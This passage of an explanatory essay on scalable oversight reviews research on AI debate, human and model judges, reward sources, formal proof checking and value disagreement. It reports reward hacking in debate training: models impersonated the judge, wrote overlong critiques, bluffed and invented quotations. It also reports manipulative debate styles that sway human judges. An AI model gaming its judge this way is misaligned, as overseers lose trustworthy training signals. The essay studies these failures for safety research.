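whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

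For an argument d levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With d at 3, that is about 0.004 for the drug argument but only one hundred-millionth for the proof, which is far too little to guide training. Stability matters only for accepting good arguments. Without it, the estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from winning on average, at the cost of also rejecting correct arguments that depend on every step. (An early version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

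The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. It works poorly for long chains of deduction, but a proof checker can often verify those without a human judge.

### People as judges of debates

The theory assumes that people judge small claims correctly, and only experiments can show how often they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a mistaken view of the topic. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

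| Form of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote among several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

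This is the best recent evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, though the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below chance, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. After the debate, its members were right only nine percentage points more often than people with a single adviser, and each group had only about 100 people. An accuracy of 58% is also low for training labels, and adding more judges would help only with mistakes that they do not share.

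Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's habits. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. The researchers gave this style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. It moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Only 30% of participants identified which side was using it, and those who did chose that side less often than the other participants (48% against 63%).

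The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so the figure does not show how persuasive an average debate would be. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is hard to interpret because the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within each. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

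Simpler help can mislead people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, and participants adopted the model's wrong answer more than half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in a fact-checking task, raters who saw an AI assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong.

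Developers most need a human verdict in these cases. If raters accept whatever the assistant concludes, their labels reflect only the assistant's judgement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same danger when a persuasive explanation accompanies the answer. One possible remedy is to show raters evidence they can check but withhold the assistant's verdict.

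### Weaker models as judges

Researchers can run far more debates when an AI model serves as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming and visual logic problems. The judge decided whether the strong model's answer was correct. In one condition, only the strong model spoke, defending its answer. In the other, a critic also examined the answer and said whether it agreed.

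With three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that counts correct and incorrect answers equally, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. With the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own after receiving the critique. Further rounds of argument added nothing to a single critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic can only help a judge with faults that the critic can recognise.

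A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may still fail once a model trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

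In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it earned a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two baselines.

A gain of two points is small. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

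Debate did not automatically stop critics from exploiting the judge. In early tests, critics learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers set a limit of 150 words or fewer and penalised longer critiques. Such a limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics bluffed and invented quotations. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded critics for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critics learned this only slowly, although they could learn to recognise wrong solutions when trained to do so directly. A model may therefore be able to recognise a wrong answer but unable to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong.

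Models also differ from people as judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A protocol that works with one judge should therefore be tested again before it is used with another.

### Rewards that do not come from a rater

Yang and colleagues, in their August 2026 survey, classify rewards by the evidence behind them:

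| Evidence for the reward | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's judgement of each case | A rater compares two essays | Includes the rater's mistakes |
| A reusable evaluator built from human judgements | A reward model, or an AI judge with a written checklist | Can repeat human mistakes and add its own |
| The model's own outputs | A reward for giving the model's most common answer | Can reward the model's consistent mistakes |
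| A stored reference | A reward for reasoning that makes a known answer more likely | Needs a good reference, and may miss other good answers |
| The environment | Software tests, games or a proof checker | May measure only part of the goal |

The survey also ranks training methods from L0 to L4 by how much continuing work they require from people. Individual human judgements are L0, reusable evaluators are L1, and the last three rows of the table are L2. At L3, people no longer need to keep designing the training tasks and environments, and at L4 these develop together with the rewards and the model.

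These methods reduce human work, but they do not always provide information that raters lack. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 60 out of 100 attempts. Training it to agree with the majority requires no human rater, but it rewards those 60 attempts as if they were correct and makes the mistake more common.

Rewards from the environment can provide that knowledge, because they depend on what happens when somebody runs the program or checks the proof. In the earlier example, a program loses data when two users save at the same moment. A rater may prefer it for its clear comments, but a test that simulates two simultaneous saves will fail it. A test with only one user will pass it and so, by the formal result on added signals, does not lower the floor on error.

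A computer can also run tests on programs the policy writes that are unlike any in the original data. But once its programs differ enough from that data, the policy may find ways to pass the tests without doing the task. People then have to use their judgement earlier, when they decide what to test.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can take over some of the work of judging a proof from people, but not all of it. In the language Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read it.

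Nobody would have to judge whether the argument was convincing, so human readers' blind spots would not affect the check. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a proof checker's acceptance does not show that the theorem was translated correctly into formal language.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some inputs s equals the infinite sum

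1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. An infinite sum defines the function only for inputs whose real part is above 1, and mathematicians extend it to other inputs by a different method. A formal statement that covered only the inputs where the sum works would be easy to prove, because the function has no zeros there, but the proof would have no bearing on the hypothesis. A statement that used the sum everywhere would be false, because Lean's mathematical library gives infinite sums the value zero when they don't converge, which would add zeros the real function doesn't have. A proof checker cannot detect either mistake, because both statements are legitimate mathematics.

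*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to this library. Checking such a statement means reading a few lines and the definitions behind them, which requires a specialist but is far less work than checking the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to specify, because mathematicians have agreed on its statement for more than a century. For most software, nobody has written down everything the program should do. A specification that forbids losing data must define when a file counts as saved and what should happen if the power fails during a save. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mismatch between the specification and the intended goal as the main remaining risk in tasks that a machine can verify. Formal checking therefore replaces a long judgement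 about the work with a shorter one about the goal, which is a great improvement when the goal is easier to understand than the work.

### Goals without a timely result

Many goals have no result that a program could check. Whether an explanation is clear to a beginner, or an apology is tactful, depends on how people respond to it. A developer can separate out some checkable parts, such as the facts in the explanation, but a person still has to judge the rest.

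Other goals have results that arrive too late. Suppose a model recommends a school reform whose effects take 20 years to appear. A developer cannot wait that long for each reward, and many other decisions will have affected the pupils by then. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses a process with many stages in which only the final outcome is visible. Each later stage blurs the evidence about earlier ones. If a fraction η of the signal survives each stage, the number of stages back that a learner can reliably judge is roughly

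log(n · Δ²) / log(1/η)

where n is the number of outcomes and Δ² is the strength of the original signal. In Emadi's example of a factory making computer chips, η is 0.85 and Δ² is 0.2, so 10,000 test wafers allow the learner to look back about 47 stages. Ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. With 100 outcomes, which is still more than most national reforms will ever provide, the formula gives about 18.

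Intermediate checks shorten the wait for feedback. For example, a school system can measure reading scores after one year. But someone must still judge whether those scores predict good results over the following 19 years, and that judgement may be wrong in ways that no early measurement reveals.

### Whether values have a standard beyond human verdicts

Some decisions would remain even if people knew every consequence. BlueDot gives the example of a city considering a charge for driving into the centre. A capable model might predict the effects on traffic, health and local shops better than any resident, but the city would still have to decide how much lost business to accept in return for better health.

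On one view, a model cannot be more right than people about such a trade-off, because the human verdict is the standard. The true reward and the rater reward are then the same by definition, so the judgement error in the earlier formula for regret is zero. A developer would still need enough data to predict people's verdicts in new situations. This view is most convincing for matters of taste. If a family prefers the seaside to the mountains, it makes little sense to say that a sufficiently intelligent model could prove them wrong.

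The main objection is that people can reach more than one verdict on the same question. A resident may support the charge after ten seconds and oppose it after learning how it would affect nurses on night shifts. If the considered verdict is the standard, any difference between it and the quick one is again judgement error, and ordinary RLHF collects mostly quick verdicts. People's first answers may also be unstable, as when participants in Wu's experiment failed to notice that somebody had swapped their choices.

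Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In many past societies, most people accepted slavery. Someone who treats considered verdicts as the standard can call this a mistake only if those people would have changed their minds after enough thought, whereas a realist can say they were wrong even if no amount of thought would have changed their minds. If realism is right, a whole population of careful raters could miss the same moral truth, and a superhuman model might discover it. But a developer would have no obvious way to tell such a discovery from an error.

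Even the more modest standard of considered verdicts is hard to use. The natural way to obtain them is to give raters more time, facts and opposing arguments, which is itself assisted judging. Liu and colleagues could recognise manipulation in the detective stories because they knew who was guilty. When a debate changes someone's mind about the driving charge, there is no known answer to show whether the person understands the issue better or was only swayed by a skilful debater. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they warn that weak judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones where no objective answer exists.

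A developer can at least test whether assisted verdicts are stable. If residents reach different conclusions depending on which side speaks first, or withdraw their verdict when they learn how a debater influenced them, the verdict is unlikely to be their considered view. Stability does not prove that a verdict is right, since people can hold prejudices firmly.

Shopkeepers and asthma patients may disagree about the charge even after long reflection, and anyone who averages their ratings has already decided how much weight each group deserves. Li and colleagues treat setting goals as a question of authority, which belongs to the people or institutions entitled to decide. In their view, a model can supply analysis and advice, but greater ability does not give it the right to choose the goal.
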